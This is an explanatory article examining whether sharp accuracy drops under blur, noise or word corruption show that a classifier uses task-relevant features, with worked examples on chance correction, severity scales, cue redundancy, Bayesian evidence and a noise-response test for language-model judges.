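# Does a sharp accuracy drop under degraded inputs show that a model relies on task-relevant features?

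## What does an accuracy drop under degraded inputs measure?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as a species for a photograph of a bird, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A language model that has to choose one label from a list is also a classifier. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly. Researchers often measure it again on inputs they have deliberately made worse, by blurring, cropping or adding noise to an image, or by misspelling, deleting or shuffling the words of a text. Each controlled worsening is called a degradation, its strength is called its severity, and a plot of accuracy against severity is called a degradation curve. Most degradation curves go down, but people disagree about what a sharp drop means.

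In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers that sort photographs into 200 bird species, using clean photographs and the same photographs degraded in ten ways, each at five severities. Accuracy was 75 to 78% on the clean photographs and 16 to 29% at the harshest severity, averaged over the ten kinds of degradation. In one example from a separate set of everyday photographs, scattered black and white pixels left a sulphur-crested cockatoo plainly visible, but the prediction changed to American egret, another white bird.

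The classifier may have made that mistake because it relied on the crest and the bill, and the noise wiped out both, leaving only a large white shape. If so, it failed because it had been using task-relevant features.

### The claim and its rivals

The strongest fair version of the claim is that if a classifier does well on clean inputs, but its accuracy falls quickly when a degradation removes the details the task depends on, it was probably using those details. The reasoning is that if it had relied on something broad and hard to destroy, such as the overall colour of the picture or the fact that one species is more common than the rest, the same degradation would have lowered its accuracy only slightly. On this view, the drop is evidence that the model relies on the right features, but not proof.

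Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) come closest to stating the claim explicitly in *Noise-Response Calibration*, which studies language models used in place of human labellers. They propose testing such a model before deployment by adding increasing amounts of noise to its inputs and checking that its performance gets worse. They mainly argue the converse of the claim, that a model whose performance does not get worse is exploiting artefacts or barely responding to the task's signal. They are more guarded about the drop itself, and call their results consistent with the idea that sensitivity to noise tracks reliance on task-relevant signal. This caution is warranted because even if the accuracy of every good classifier fell under noise, the accuracy of some bad ones might fall too.

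An older version of this inference is about datasets rather than models. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted whole classes of words, such as all the nouns, from a test of sentence understanding. They took high accuracy on the altered text as a sign that the dataset contained artefacts, and a large drop as a sign that it properly challenged a model's reasoning. Knowing that a dataset is a good test is not enough to know how a given model passed it.

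There are at least three other explanations for a fast drop.

- **A fragile shortcut.** A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Imagine that every egret picture in the training set carries a photographer's tiny watermark. A little blur removes the watermark long before it hides the bird, and accuracy collapses in a classifier that never learned anything about egrets.
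- **Distribution shift**, meaning a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in the test. Blurred photographs may still contain enough to tell the species, but a model that has only ever met sharp ones may handle them badly; in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024), a classifier trained on clean images lost accuracy faster than one trained on corrupted images.
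- **A task that simply needs fine detail.** Any competent solver would then do badly once the detail has gone, and the drop describes the task more than the model.

The bird experiment gives some support to the last of these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also tested the same kinds of classifier, on top of the same image encoder, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories. At the harshest severity, accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35%, a milder drop than with the birds. One would expect this, because two species of sparrow differ by smaller marks than a teapot and a lorry do. But the bird set also has far fewer training images, and we cannot separate the two causes from this comparison. Several explanations could also hold at once.

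### Two meanings of "task-specific"

A feature here is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. Some features are generic patterns, such as overall brightness, how often common words occur, or which label is most frequent. Others are narrow, and describing them as "task-specific" causes confusion because the phrase has two meanings.

"Task-specific" can mean "relevant to the task". The curve of a bill and the bars on a wing are task-relevant features because they belong to the bird, so they should still predict the species in a new country with a new camera. But "task-specific" can also mean "peculiar to this dataset", and in that sense the imaginary watermark is task-specific too. In the neutral sense, a task-specific signature is a narrow pattern that predicts the labels of one task, whether it is task-relevant or an accident of data collection.

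Some datasets do contain accidental patterns that predict the label. MNLI, a widely used test, consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The task should require both sentences, but in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a very simple classifier on the second sentences alone, and it got 54.3% right, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Part of the reason is that the people who wrote the contradictions tended to use "not", "no" and "never", so these words help identify contradictions in MNLI even though they are a poor guide to whether one sentence contradicts another.

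At best, then, a sharp drop distinguishes narrow features from broad ones. To show that a model relies on task-relevant features, the drop would have to distinguish relevant features such as bills from irrelevant ones such as watermarks, and it seems that a degradation can destroy either.

### How to measure sharpness

A drop is sharp when accuracy falls a lot over a small increase in severity. There are several ways to measure sharpness, and they can give conflicting results.

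The simplest summary of an accuracy curve is the slope of a straight line fitted to it. Khomiakov and Frellsen fit such a line to repeated measurements at each noise level and test whether its slope is reliably below zero. This test detects a decline, but they acknowledge that it describes the decline's shape poorly. Suppose one classifier scores 95, 83, 71, 59 and 47% at five evenly spaced severities, and another scores 95, 95, 95, 55 and 55%. The best-fitting line for both falls 12 points per step, although the first classifier declines steadily and the second loses 40 points in a single step. Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) observed sudden drops like this in *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures*. As they compressed images more heavily, accuracy hardly changed until the compression-quality setting reached 20, and below that the accuracy of two of the networks fell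 steeply.

Another measure is the severity at which half of the above-chance accuracy has gone. Chance level is the accuracy that uninformed guessing would reach, so for a two-label classifier with 95% clean accuracy the halfway mark is 72.5%, midway between 95 and 50. The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus. There, as *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* sets out, the standard curve for the proportion of correct answers at stimulus level *x* is

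ψ(*x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · *F*(*x*)

where γ is the guess rate, λ is the rate of slips that have nothing to do with the stimulus, and *F* is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. *F* has a threshold, which fixes where the climb happens, and a slope, which fixes how abrupt it is. Researchers now apply the same method to models: *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) takes a model that judges which of two charts shows the stronger correlation and finds the difference at which it is right 75% of the time, halfway between chance and perfect.

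The threshold at which accuracy starts to fall and the slope of the fall can vary independently, but everyday talk of a "sharp drop" doesn't distinguish them. One classifier may start to lose accuracy at the first trace of blur but lose it slowly, while another may stay accurate until the blur is heavy and then lose accuracy quickly. Anyone who draws a conclusion from sharpness should say whether they mean the threshold or the slope.

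### Correcting for chance

The halfway mark already depends on chance level, and so should any comparison between tasks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps, or chance-corrected retention:

*R* = (degraded accuracy − chance) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance)

A value of 100% means the model has lost no accuracy, and 0% means it does no better than guessing. Two classifiers might both start at 95% accuracy, one with two equally common labels and the other with five.

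| | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% | 20% |
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Degraded accuracy | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Raw drop | 22.5 points | 37.5 points |
| Degraded ÷ clean, uncorrected | 76% | 61% |
| Chance-corrected retention | 50% | 50% |

Both classifiers lost half of their accuracy above chance. The five-label classifier lost 37.5 of 75 points, and the other lost 22.5 of 45. The five-label classifier looks much more sensitive in raw points only because it had more accuracy above chance to lose. Dividing degraded accuracy by clean accuracy, as *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for blurred images, does not fix this, because both accuracies still include correct guesses.

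Chance level does not explain every difference in slope, though. Khomiakov and Frellsen found a gentle slope of −0.21 for IMDB film reviews, which have two labels, and a steep one of −0.41 for Yelp reviews, which have five. They suggest the different chance levels, 50% and 20%, as a plausible reason. But SST-2, another set of film-review texts with two labels, had the steepest slope of all, −0.42. Since a task with a 50% chance level can evidently have a slope twice as steep as IMDB's, something else must contribute to IMDB's gentle slope.

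The right chance baseline also depends on how common each label is in the test set. If 70% of the test photographs show pigeons, a classifier that always answers "pigeon" scores 70%, however blurred the photographs are. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports three benchmarks on which a heavily compressed language model reached respectable raw accuracy while giving the same label every time. The paper therefore counts a capability as real only if accuracy clearly beats both uniform guessing and the share of the most common label, and it adds a check that weights all labels equally.

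For models that answer questions about images, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses another baseline, the model's accuracy with no image. Its measure divides the drop by the accuracy the model gains from having the image. This seems the right choice for measuring what a model takes from the image, since much of its accuracy may come from the wording of the question.

None of these baselines corrects for a shift in which answer the model prefers. Degraded inputs can push a model towards one answer, which lowers accuracy even if the model still separates the cases fairly well. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items when the nouns were deleted, up from 52% on intact text. By raw accuracy, it retained only 22% of its above-chance performance. Retention rose to 49% when they subtracted each answer's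 average score across all items from its score on each item, which cancels a constant preference. The apparent loss fell from 78% to 51%, so roughly a third of it came from a shifted preference rather than lost information.

### Floor effects

A model that is near chance on clean inputs can't lose much accuracy when the inputs are degraded. Suppose a five-label classifier gets 26% on clean inputs. Its accuracy can fall by only 6 points before it reaches the 20% expected by chance, and with 200 test inputs the sampling error on the clean score alone is about 6 points either way. A flat curve here is therefore not evidence that the model is robust or that it relies on generic patterns. Retention is also unreliable because it divides by the 6-point margin above chance, so a 3-point error in the degraded score changes retention by 50 percentage points.

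Comparing the accuracy drop with the benefit a model gets from the picture can reverse a conclusion about robustness. Saxena and colleagues tested several models, including Qwen3-VL-4B. Seeing the picture raised its accuracy by 48.2 points on a benchmark of mostly visual questions, but by only 7.1 points on a benchmark of professional-level problems. Degrading the picture lowered accuracy by at most 26.3 points on the first benchmark and 7.4 on the second. The smaller drop makes the model look far sturdier on the professional problems, even though the worst degradation removed all of the picture's benefit there and only a little over half of it on the visual questions.

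It is sensible to leave out questions that a model answers no better than chance on clean inputs. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps a family of questions only if the model's clean accuracy beats chance in a statistical test, and so drops one model's questions about distance. Once accuracy has fallen to chance, further noise cannot lower it, so a straight line fitted through the flat part of the curve as well will understate how steep the fall was. Zhang and colleagues set their harshest level of degradation so that accuracy stayed above chance.

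### Severity has no common unit

How sharp an accuracy drop looks also depends on the scale used to measure degradation. Roy and colleagues measured noise by its variance, speckle by the fraction of pixels it replaced, blur by the width of the blurring window in pixels, and compression by a quality setting on which lower values mean more degradation. There is no way to convert a unit of variance into a pixel of blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), the standard benchmark in this area, gives each kind of corruption five numbered levels, which is convenient but makes level 3 of one kind look equivalent to level 3 of another.

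The size of an accuracy drop depends on the type of degradation as well as its severity. Saxena and colleagues found that the mildest setting of glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening lowered it by 1.6. Using a physical measure of damage does not remove this dependence. In the ImageNet tests by Zhang and colleagues, blanking out large patches at the harshest level caused more damage than random noise by a standard measure of pixel error, but the classifiers kept 47 to 54% accuracy with patches missing and only 5 to 9% under the noise.

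Even for one kind of degradation, the shape of the accuracy curve depends on how the experimenter spaces the axis. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, covered part of each image with a single square and plotted accuracy against the length of its side. The hidden area grows with the square of that length, so halfway along the axis the square covers only a quarter of its final area. Lohn notes that accuracy should therefore be expected to fall slowly at first and then faster. The same measurements would look more even if plotted against area. In principle, changing the spacing of the axis can turn any steadily falling curve into a straight line or a sharp drop.

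Some methods partly correct for differences in difficulty between corruptions. The standard benchmark divides a classifier's error on each corruption by a fixed baseline network's error, as *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) explains. The study of repair boundaries picks, for each degradation, the lowest tested severity that lowers accuracy by about 15 points. This makes degradations comparable for other questions, but it can't show which of them lowers accuracy more.

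The safest comparison is between two classifiers on the same degraded inputs. Relabelling the severity axis then moves both curves together, so it cannot change which classifier kept more of its above-chance accuracy at any given level. A claim about one classifier alone, such as "accuracy fell sharply under blur", can depend on how the axis is labelled.

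## Why might relying on the right features make accuracy fall quickly?

Blurring a photograph of a bird without regard to its label can remove information about the species but can't add any. Suppose a classifier identifies one kind of sparrow by a thin stripe above the eye. Once the blur removes the stripe, accuracy has to fall unless something else in the picture indicates the same species.

Accuracy should fall quickly because fine details disappear over a narrow range of degradation severity. A stripe five pixels wide is still visible after a one-pixel blur but not after a twenty-pixel one, so a classifier that depends on the stripe will lose most of its accuracy between those two settings.

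This argument goes from the features to the drop, whereas the claim goes from the drop back to the features.

### The best achievable accuracy cannot rise

The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which an operation that depends only on a signal cannot increase the signal's information about something else. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) proves a version for classification with two labels. In this version, a degradation that depends only on the picture cannot raise the highest achievable accuracy, which is that of an ideal classifier that knows exactly how often each possible picture goes with each label.

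To see why, imagine a test with 100 items but only two distinct pictures, A and B. Picture A shows a cockatoo 40 times and an egret 10 times, and for B it is the other way round. The ideal classifier answers "cockatoo" for A and "egret" for B, and gets 80 right. If blur makes A and B look identical, only one picture is left, with 50 cockatoos and 50 egrets, and no classifier can expect to get more than 50 right. In symbols,

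ceiling = ½ + ½ · Σ |P(*x*, cockatoo) − P(*x*, egret)|

where the sum runs over all possible pictures *x*. Merging two pictures adds their differences together before taking the absolute value. Differences with opposite signs cancel, and differences with the same sign add up to what they were before.

Liu and colleagues also give the exact condition for the accuracy ceiling to stay the same. No degraded picture can be one that could have come both from an original that favoured one label and from an original that favoured the other. If the blur had merged A with another picture that usually shows a cockatoo, the ideal classifier would have been as accurate as before. A degradation can thus destroy a lot of detail without lowering the ceiling.

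The degradation does have to ignore the label. If an experimenter blurred only the egrets, the blur would give the answer away.

### Real classifiers are below the ceiling

The theorem is about an ideal classifier, and a real one can gain from an operation that discards information. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a nearly ideal learner that estimates the average of each class from training data and assigns each new input to the nearer average. They proved that for any finite training set, some processing step improves its accuracy. By their approximate formula, with 1,000 measurements per input, 50 training examples per class, and a best possible accuracy of 97.7%, the learner gets about 86% right. Reducing the measurements to 100 in a way that preserves the difference between the classes, then retraining, raises this to about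 96%, although the best possible accuracy is still 97.7%. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) generalises the point with the example of an encrypted message, which contains the secret but is useless to a reader without the computing power to decrypt it.

Adding noise can improve a model's accuracy even without retraining. Ludwig (2025), in *Stochastic Resonance Improves the Detection of Low Contrast Images*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with an extra label for an empty image. The network got about 95% of normal images right, but when Ludwig lowered the contrast far enough, it usually labelled the digits as empty. Adding random noise to the faint images restored part of the accuracy. The effect disappeared in networks without the "empty" label, so the noise seems to have helped by pushing faint digits over the network's threshold for detecting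 anything.

This is an unusual case. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) found that their digit networks did best on clean test images, no matter how much noise the networks were trained with. Still, the theorem alone does not guarantee that a given model's accuracy will fall. The model must also use the part of the input that the degradation destroys, and what remains must contain no adequate substitute.

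### Three conclusions from one drop

When accuracy does fall, someone might draw any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

- the model uses the input that the experimenter degraded;
- its evidence is concentrated in a few fragile cues;
- those cues are the task-relevant ones.

The drop supports the claim that the model uses the input. In a standard measure of this, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a variable as its expected loss when noise has made that variable uninformative, divided by its expected loss normally. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. The noise must leave the variable's overall distribution unchanged, so they swap its values between cases. Ordinary blur changes the distribution, so some of the resulting drop may come from distribution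 shift.

A model can rely on a variable in this sense whether or not it *should* use it. Fisher and colleagues used their method to measure how much COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, depended on race and sex. They concluded that these and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. If scrambling race had caused a sharp drop in accuracy, that would not have suggested that the score was using the right features.

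They also stress that equally accurate models may rely on entirely different variables. A drop in one bird classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how another classifier with the same clean accuracy works.

### One strong cue or sixteen weak ones

A numerical example makes it easier to judge whether a drop shows that the evidence is concentrated. Suppose a cue is a single measurement, such as the curvature of the bill, scaled so that cockatoos average +1 and egrets average −1. Individual birds vary around their species' average in a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. With equal numbers of the two species, the best rule is to answer "cockatoo" whenever the cue is positive, which is right 97.7% of the time.

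A second classifier has sixteen cues with the same averages, but each is much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 2. On its own, such a cue is right only 69% of the time. If the cues vary independently, however, averaging all sixteen divides the standard deviation by four, to 0.5, so this classifier is also right 97.7% of the time. For *k* such cues with standard deviation *s*, and independent noise of standard deviation *n* on each, accuracy is

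Φ(√*k* ÷ √(*s*² + *n*²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Noise added to each cue (standard deviation) | One strong cue | Sixteen weak cues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 68.6% | 92.1% |

At the higher noise level, the single-cue classifier keeps 39% of its above-chance accuracy, while the classifier that uses several weak cues keeps 88%. The difference comes from redundancy, since noise on one weak cue tends to cancel noise on another, but nothing offsets noise on the single strong cue. Unfamiliar inputs do not contribute to the difference, because cutting at zero remains the best possible rule at every noise level and retraining would not help.

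Fisher and colleagues' measure distinguishes how much a classifier relies on its cues overall from how concentrated that reliance is. Scrambling all the cues together reduces either classifier to guessing and multiplies its error by about 22, so both depend completely on their input. Scrambling one of the sixteen weak cues raises the error only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

The strong cue could be the brightness of a photographer's watermark instead of the curvature of the bill. The numbers in the table would stay the same, because the formula contains only averages, spreads and the number of cues. The sixteen weak cues could also be real markings on the plumage, in which case the classifier with the right features would have the nearly flat curve.

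### Why a steep slope is only partial evidence of concentration

The comparison in the table depends on adding the same absolute amount of noise to every cue. If the noise were twice each cue's spread, both classifiers would fall to 81.4%. Khomiakov and Frellsen take an intermediate approach in their tests on tabular data, scaling the noise to each column's overall variance, which includes the gap between the classes. With noise equal to that variance, the single-cue classifier would score 79.3% and the sixteen-cue one 90.9%. The sixteen-cue classifier would still score higher, but by less than at either noise level in the table.

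Redundancy also protects only against noise that differs from cue to cue. If one random disturbance shifts all sixteen cues together, averaging does not remove it, and accuracy falls to 81.4% and then 68.6%, just as with one cue. The same limit applies to populations of nerve cells. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* explains that when cells share noise in the same direction as the signal, adding more cells cannot average it away.

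A deliberate shift reduces accuracy even further. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a classifier that averages many very weak cues. Suppose there are 900 cues, each with an average of +0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Each cue is right only 54% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who moves every cue by 0.2 towards the wrong label reduces accuracy to about 0.1%, even though the evidence is spread evenly across all 900 cues. Independent random noise of the same size leaves accuracy above 99%.

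Natural degradations probably fall somewhere between independent noise and a coordinated shift. Blur weakens every fine marking in a photograph at once, so sixteen small markings may give much less protection than the table shows. Khomiakov and Frellsen found little difference in average accuracy between independent noise and noise that followed the correlations between columns, but individual datasets did differ. Accuracy declined reliably under both kinds of noise in 32 classification datasets, under correlated noise alone in 11, and under independent noise alone in 6. Their correlated noise doesn't test the worst case, because the correlations between columns need not line up with the difference between the labels.

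Training also affects how quickly accuracy falls. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) examines a detector of events in sensor data, scored by how often it ranks a real event above a non-event, where 0.5 is chance. The detector was trained with sensors randomly disabled, and it scored 0.899 when noise was about three times as powerful as the signal. Switching off most of its parallel branches lowered the score only to 0.853, but an otherwise identical model trained without randomly disabling sensors scored 0.603.

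The branches are redundant parts of the network, while the table is about redundant evidence in the input, so the result doesn't count against that second kind of redundancy as the explanation. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) found that training a classifier on inputs with randomly deleted features encourages it to give every feature some weight, which helps when other features are missing. Disabling sensors during training may have had a similar effect on the detector. If so, two models with access to the same sixteen cues could have very different slopes, because one learned to use them all and the other learned to use only a few.

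### Why the drop does not reach relevance

Even a clear demonstration that a model depends on one or two cues would not show which cues they are. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment that made all the dog pictures in a collection brighter and all the cat pictures darker. A network trained on them classified test pictures altered in the same way perfectly but failed completely on the originals. It had relied on a single cue, brightness, which had nothing to do with cats or dogs.

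There is a geometrical way to see why a noise test in particular cannot settle the matter. A linear classifier adds up its inputs with fixed weights and compares the total with a cut-off, which divides the space of possible images with a flat boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show that for such a classifier the error rate in random noise fixes the distance from an image to that boundary:

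distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, the boundary is at a distance of 0.23. Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues tested several networks on two standard image collections, most images came close to fitting this relationship.

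An accuracy curve under this kind of noise is therefore roughly a measure of how near the test images are to the decision boundary. It does not show whether crossing that boundary means changing a bill or a watermark. Khomiakov and Frellsen acknowledge a related ambiguity in their results. Scores on noise-sensitive datasets varied more between repeated trials, which they note can happen when predictions are close to the boundary.

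### How far a drop should move someone's opinion

None of this makes the drop worthless as evidence. A hypothesis gains support from an observation to the extent that it made the observation more likely than its rivals did, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* develops through Bayes' theorem. For two hypotheses about a classifier, the theorem gives

odds after the drop = odds before × P(drop | relevant features) ÷ P(drop | shortcut)

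The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the probability of a sharp drop is 0.8 for a classifier that relies on relevant features and 0.6 for one that relies on a shortcut, the ratio is 1.33. Observing a sharp drop would then raise the probability that the classifier relies on relevant features from 50% to 57%. These values are illustrative, but 0.6 is plausible if many shortcuts are small or faint enough that degradation easily destroys them.

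A third hypothesis, that the classifier relies on a generic pattern such as overall colour, makes it clearer what a sharp drop can show. Suppose that a sharp drop has a probability of only 0.1 under this hypothesis, and that all three hypotheses start out equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Probability of a sharp drop | Belief before | Belief after a drop | Belief after no drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
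| Relevant features | 0.8 | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| Shortcut | 0.6 | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Generic pattern | 0.1 | 33% | 7% | 60% |

The drop nearly rules out the generic pattern, which accounts for most of the gain in probability for relevant features. The odds of relevant features against a shortcut are still 57 to 43. With these values, the absence of a drop is stronger evidence than a drop, because it halves those odds, while a drop raises them by only a third. This is a reason to be more comfortable with the converse that Khomiakov and Frellsen mainly defend than with the claim itself.

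A large likelihood ratio requires a drop that would be unlikely if the model relied on a shortcut. Making the drop more likely under relevant features helps very little. Even if relevant features guaranteed a drop, confidence that the model relies on them would reach only 63% if the drop had a 0.6 probability under a shortcut. Cutting that 0.6 to 0.1 raises the confidence to 89%, even with the probability under relevant features still at 0.8.

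Knowledge of the dataset can sometimes help rule out a shortcut. If the only plausible shortcut in a set of bird photographs is the background colour, mild pixel noise will barely affect that colour, so a sharp drop in accuracy under the noise is strong evidence against the model relying on it. The choice of degradation matters because worsening an image's quality may leave a shortcut's link to the label intact, as *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) points out. An experimenter can also degrade the suspected feature alone.

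A precise prediction also helps. If someone measures the eye stripe and predicts in advance that accuracy will collapse at a blur of about five pixels, that prediction could easily fail. The probability of a collapse at that point might be only 0.4 if the model relies on relevant features, but if it is 0.05 under a shortcut, the collapse is eight times as likely under relevant features.

Stronger degradation can make the test less informative. At the harshest settings nearly every classifier fails, so the probability of a sharp drop approaches 1 whether or not the model relies on task-relevant features, and the ratio of the two probabilities also approaches 1. Distribution shift has the same effect. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) notes that it lowers the performance of almost any model, whether or not the model learned the wrong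 features.

Testing several kinds of degradation also helps less than it might seem, because the accuracy drops may not be independent. Blur, noise and heavy compression can all erase the same faint watermark, so a model that relies on it and fails under blur will probably fail under the others. Five independent drops, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise a 50% probability to 81%, but drops that share a cause would raise it less. Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a pass on their test as conditional on the kinds of noise they tried, and they propose adding counterfactual changes to the input to separate reliance on the real signal from spurious sensitivity.

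## What have direct tests of the idea found?

Khomiakov and Frellsen test the idea most directly. They expect a good judge (a language model that labels data or grades other systems' output) to become less accurate as noise increases. They compare their method to mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately put small faults into a program to see whether their tests catch them.

### The protocol

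They first measure accuracy on clean inputs, then add noise at increasing levels and run the model five times at each level. They fit a straight line to all of these scores:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · severity + random error

The slope β₁ is the change in accuracy for each unit of noise severity. A one-sided test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a decline at least this clear if noise made no difference. If the p-value is below 0.05, the task is labeled "sensitive" and the model is accepted as a judge for it. Otherwise, the task is labeled "insensitive" and the model is rejected.

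For tables, they add noise drawn from a bell curve to the numeric columns. They measure its severity in decibels, so each increase of 10 multiplies the variance of the noise by ten. At severity 0, the standard deviation of the noise is 1% of the column's; at 20 it is 10%, and at 40 it is 100%. Much of the scale therefore covers very mild noise. They test each table with independent noise and again with noise that follows the correlations between its columns.

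For text, severity ranges from 0 to 1 and sets the probability of corrupting each word. The corruption might delete the word, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or insert or delete something at random.

The judge was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025. Each prompt described the dataset and gave 20 labelled examples, and for tables it showed at most ten columns. The tables came from the UCI repository, a public collection long used to compare machine-learning methods. Khomiakov and Frellsen started with 222 classification tasks and 143 regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number instead of a label. After they removed tables with too few numeric columns or too many missing values, 185 classification and 125 regression tasks remained. They obtained complete results for 138 of the classification tasks and 21 of the regression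 tasks, so the regression findings rest on about a sixth of the eligible tasks.

### Results with GPT-5-mini

Performance declined significantly on 49 of the 138 classification tasks (36%) and 5 of the 21 regression tasks (24%). It also declined on all four text datasets, which cover film reviews, business reviews and financial news. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that on many of the tables the model relied on shortcuts, such as dataset artefacts or memorised associations.

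The contrast between text and tables is hard to interpret, because the noise added to columns of numbers is measured in decibels, which have no equivalent for misspelt words. At high severity, the text noise also erased most of the words that express an opinion, so any model that had beaten chance would have got worse, including one that only looked for words like "awful". Since the model passed on all four text datasets, those results cannot show whether the test separates good judges from bad ones.

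A model counts as sensitive if its accuracy declines reliably as noise increases, even if the decline is small. On Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, accuracy fell by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in the variance of the noise. On a table about productivity in garment factories, it fell by about 0.1 points. Both count as sensitive. On a table of liver patients, accuracy rose by about 2 points for each tenfold increase, which counts as insensitive, as a flat line would. The 36% therefore includes tasks with only small declines, so the share with a sharp drop must be smaller.

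The count of 49 is also approximate. A table counts as sensitive if either kind of noise produces a significant decline, so roughly 7 to 14 of the 138 tables would be expected to qualify by chance even if noise had no effect. Some of the published labels also conflict with the p-values beside them. A regression task about superconductors is labeled sensitive to both kinds of noise despite p-values of about 0.20, and a classification task about the spine is labeled insensitive despite a p-value of 0.008 under independent noise.

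### Does the test identify bad judges?

If insensitivity is a warning sign, insensitive judges should do worse on new data. To check this, Khomiakov and Frellsen ran the model without noise on held-out rows from 124 of the smaller classification datasets. Median accuracy was 69.1% on the 41 sensitive datasets and 61.8% on the 83 insensitive ones.

The difference of 7.3 points is in the predicted direction, but its 95% interval runs from −3.6 to +18.6 points, so the result is compatible with sensitive datasets having anything from slightly lower to much higher accuracy than insensitive ones. Correcting for chance might widen the gap a little, because fewer of the sensitive datasets have only two labels (43%, against 55% of the insensitive ones, counting all 138 tasks), so guessing would score lower on them.

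Even if the difference is real, low accuracy could cause the insensitivity, since a model that barely beats always guessing the most common label has almost no accuracy to lose. Khomiakov and Frellsen anticipated this objection and say they chose GPT-5-mini with 20 examples so that the judge would be capable enough on clean inputs. But its score on clean inputs averaged only 0.56 across datasets. In three other OpenAI models they tried, going from no examples to 20 raised the average score by only 3 to 4 points.

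They compare raw accuracies without a baseline, so we can't tell how many of these tasks the model could do at all. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, checked this for Tabula-8B, a language model trained specifically on tables. On a table for predicting strokes, Tabula-8B scored 94.9%, exactly what it would have scored by always giving the most common label. It did no better than this baseline on 60 of 119 ordinary classification datasets. If GPT-5-mini failed on a similar share of the UCI tables, that would be about 70 tables, enough to account for most of the 89 insensitive ones without any shortcut or memorisation. This is only a rough guide, because the model and datasets were different.

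The variation between trials also fits this explanation. Accuracy on the sensitive datasets had a median standard deviation of 4.2 points across the five clean trials, compared with 1.8 points on the insensitive ones. If a model gives almost every row the same label, its accuracy will vary little between trials and barely change when noise is added. On a table of brain recordings used to tell whether a person's eyes are open, the fitted slope was zero to four decimal places under both kinds of noise, as it would be if the model had given every row the same label.

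### Memorisation, missing columns and repair

A model usually does better on data it has memorised, so memorisation seems an unlikely reason for low accuracy. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on well-known tables than on tables that became public only after the models' training. When they reformatted the data and slightly changed individual digits in ways that did not matter for the task, accuracy fell by an average of 6 points on the memorised tables and did not change on the new ones.

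This is the opposite of what we would expect if insensitivity were a sign of memorisation. A likely reason is that a model can recognise a memorised row only while its numbers match, so a little noise is enough to prevent recognition. GPT-4 could reproduce the entire Iris table, and Iris had one of the steepest slopes in the noise test. GPT-5-mini may not have memorised the same tables, but if it had memorised Iris, part of the decline that qualified it as a judge could have come from failing to recognise the rows.

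The ten-column limit is a simpler explanation for some of the flat curves. The share of classification datasets that counted as sensitive was much lower among the wider tables:

| Columns in the dataset | Number of datasets | Share sensitive to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 48 | 48% |
| 11–20 | 40 | 45% |
| 21–50 | 33 | 21% |
| More than 50 | 17 | 6% |

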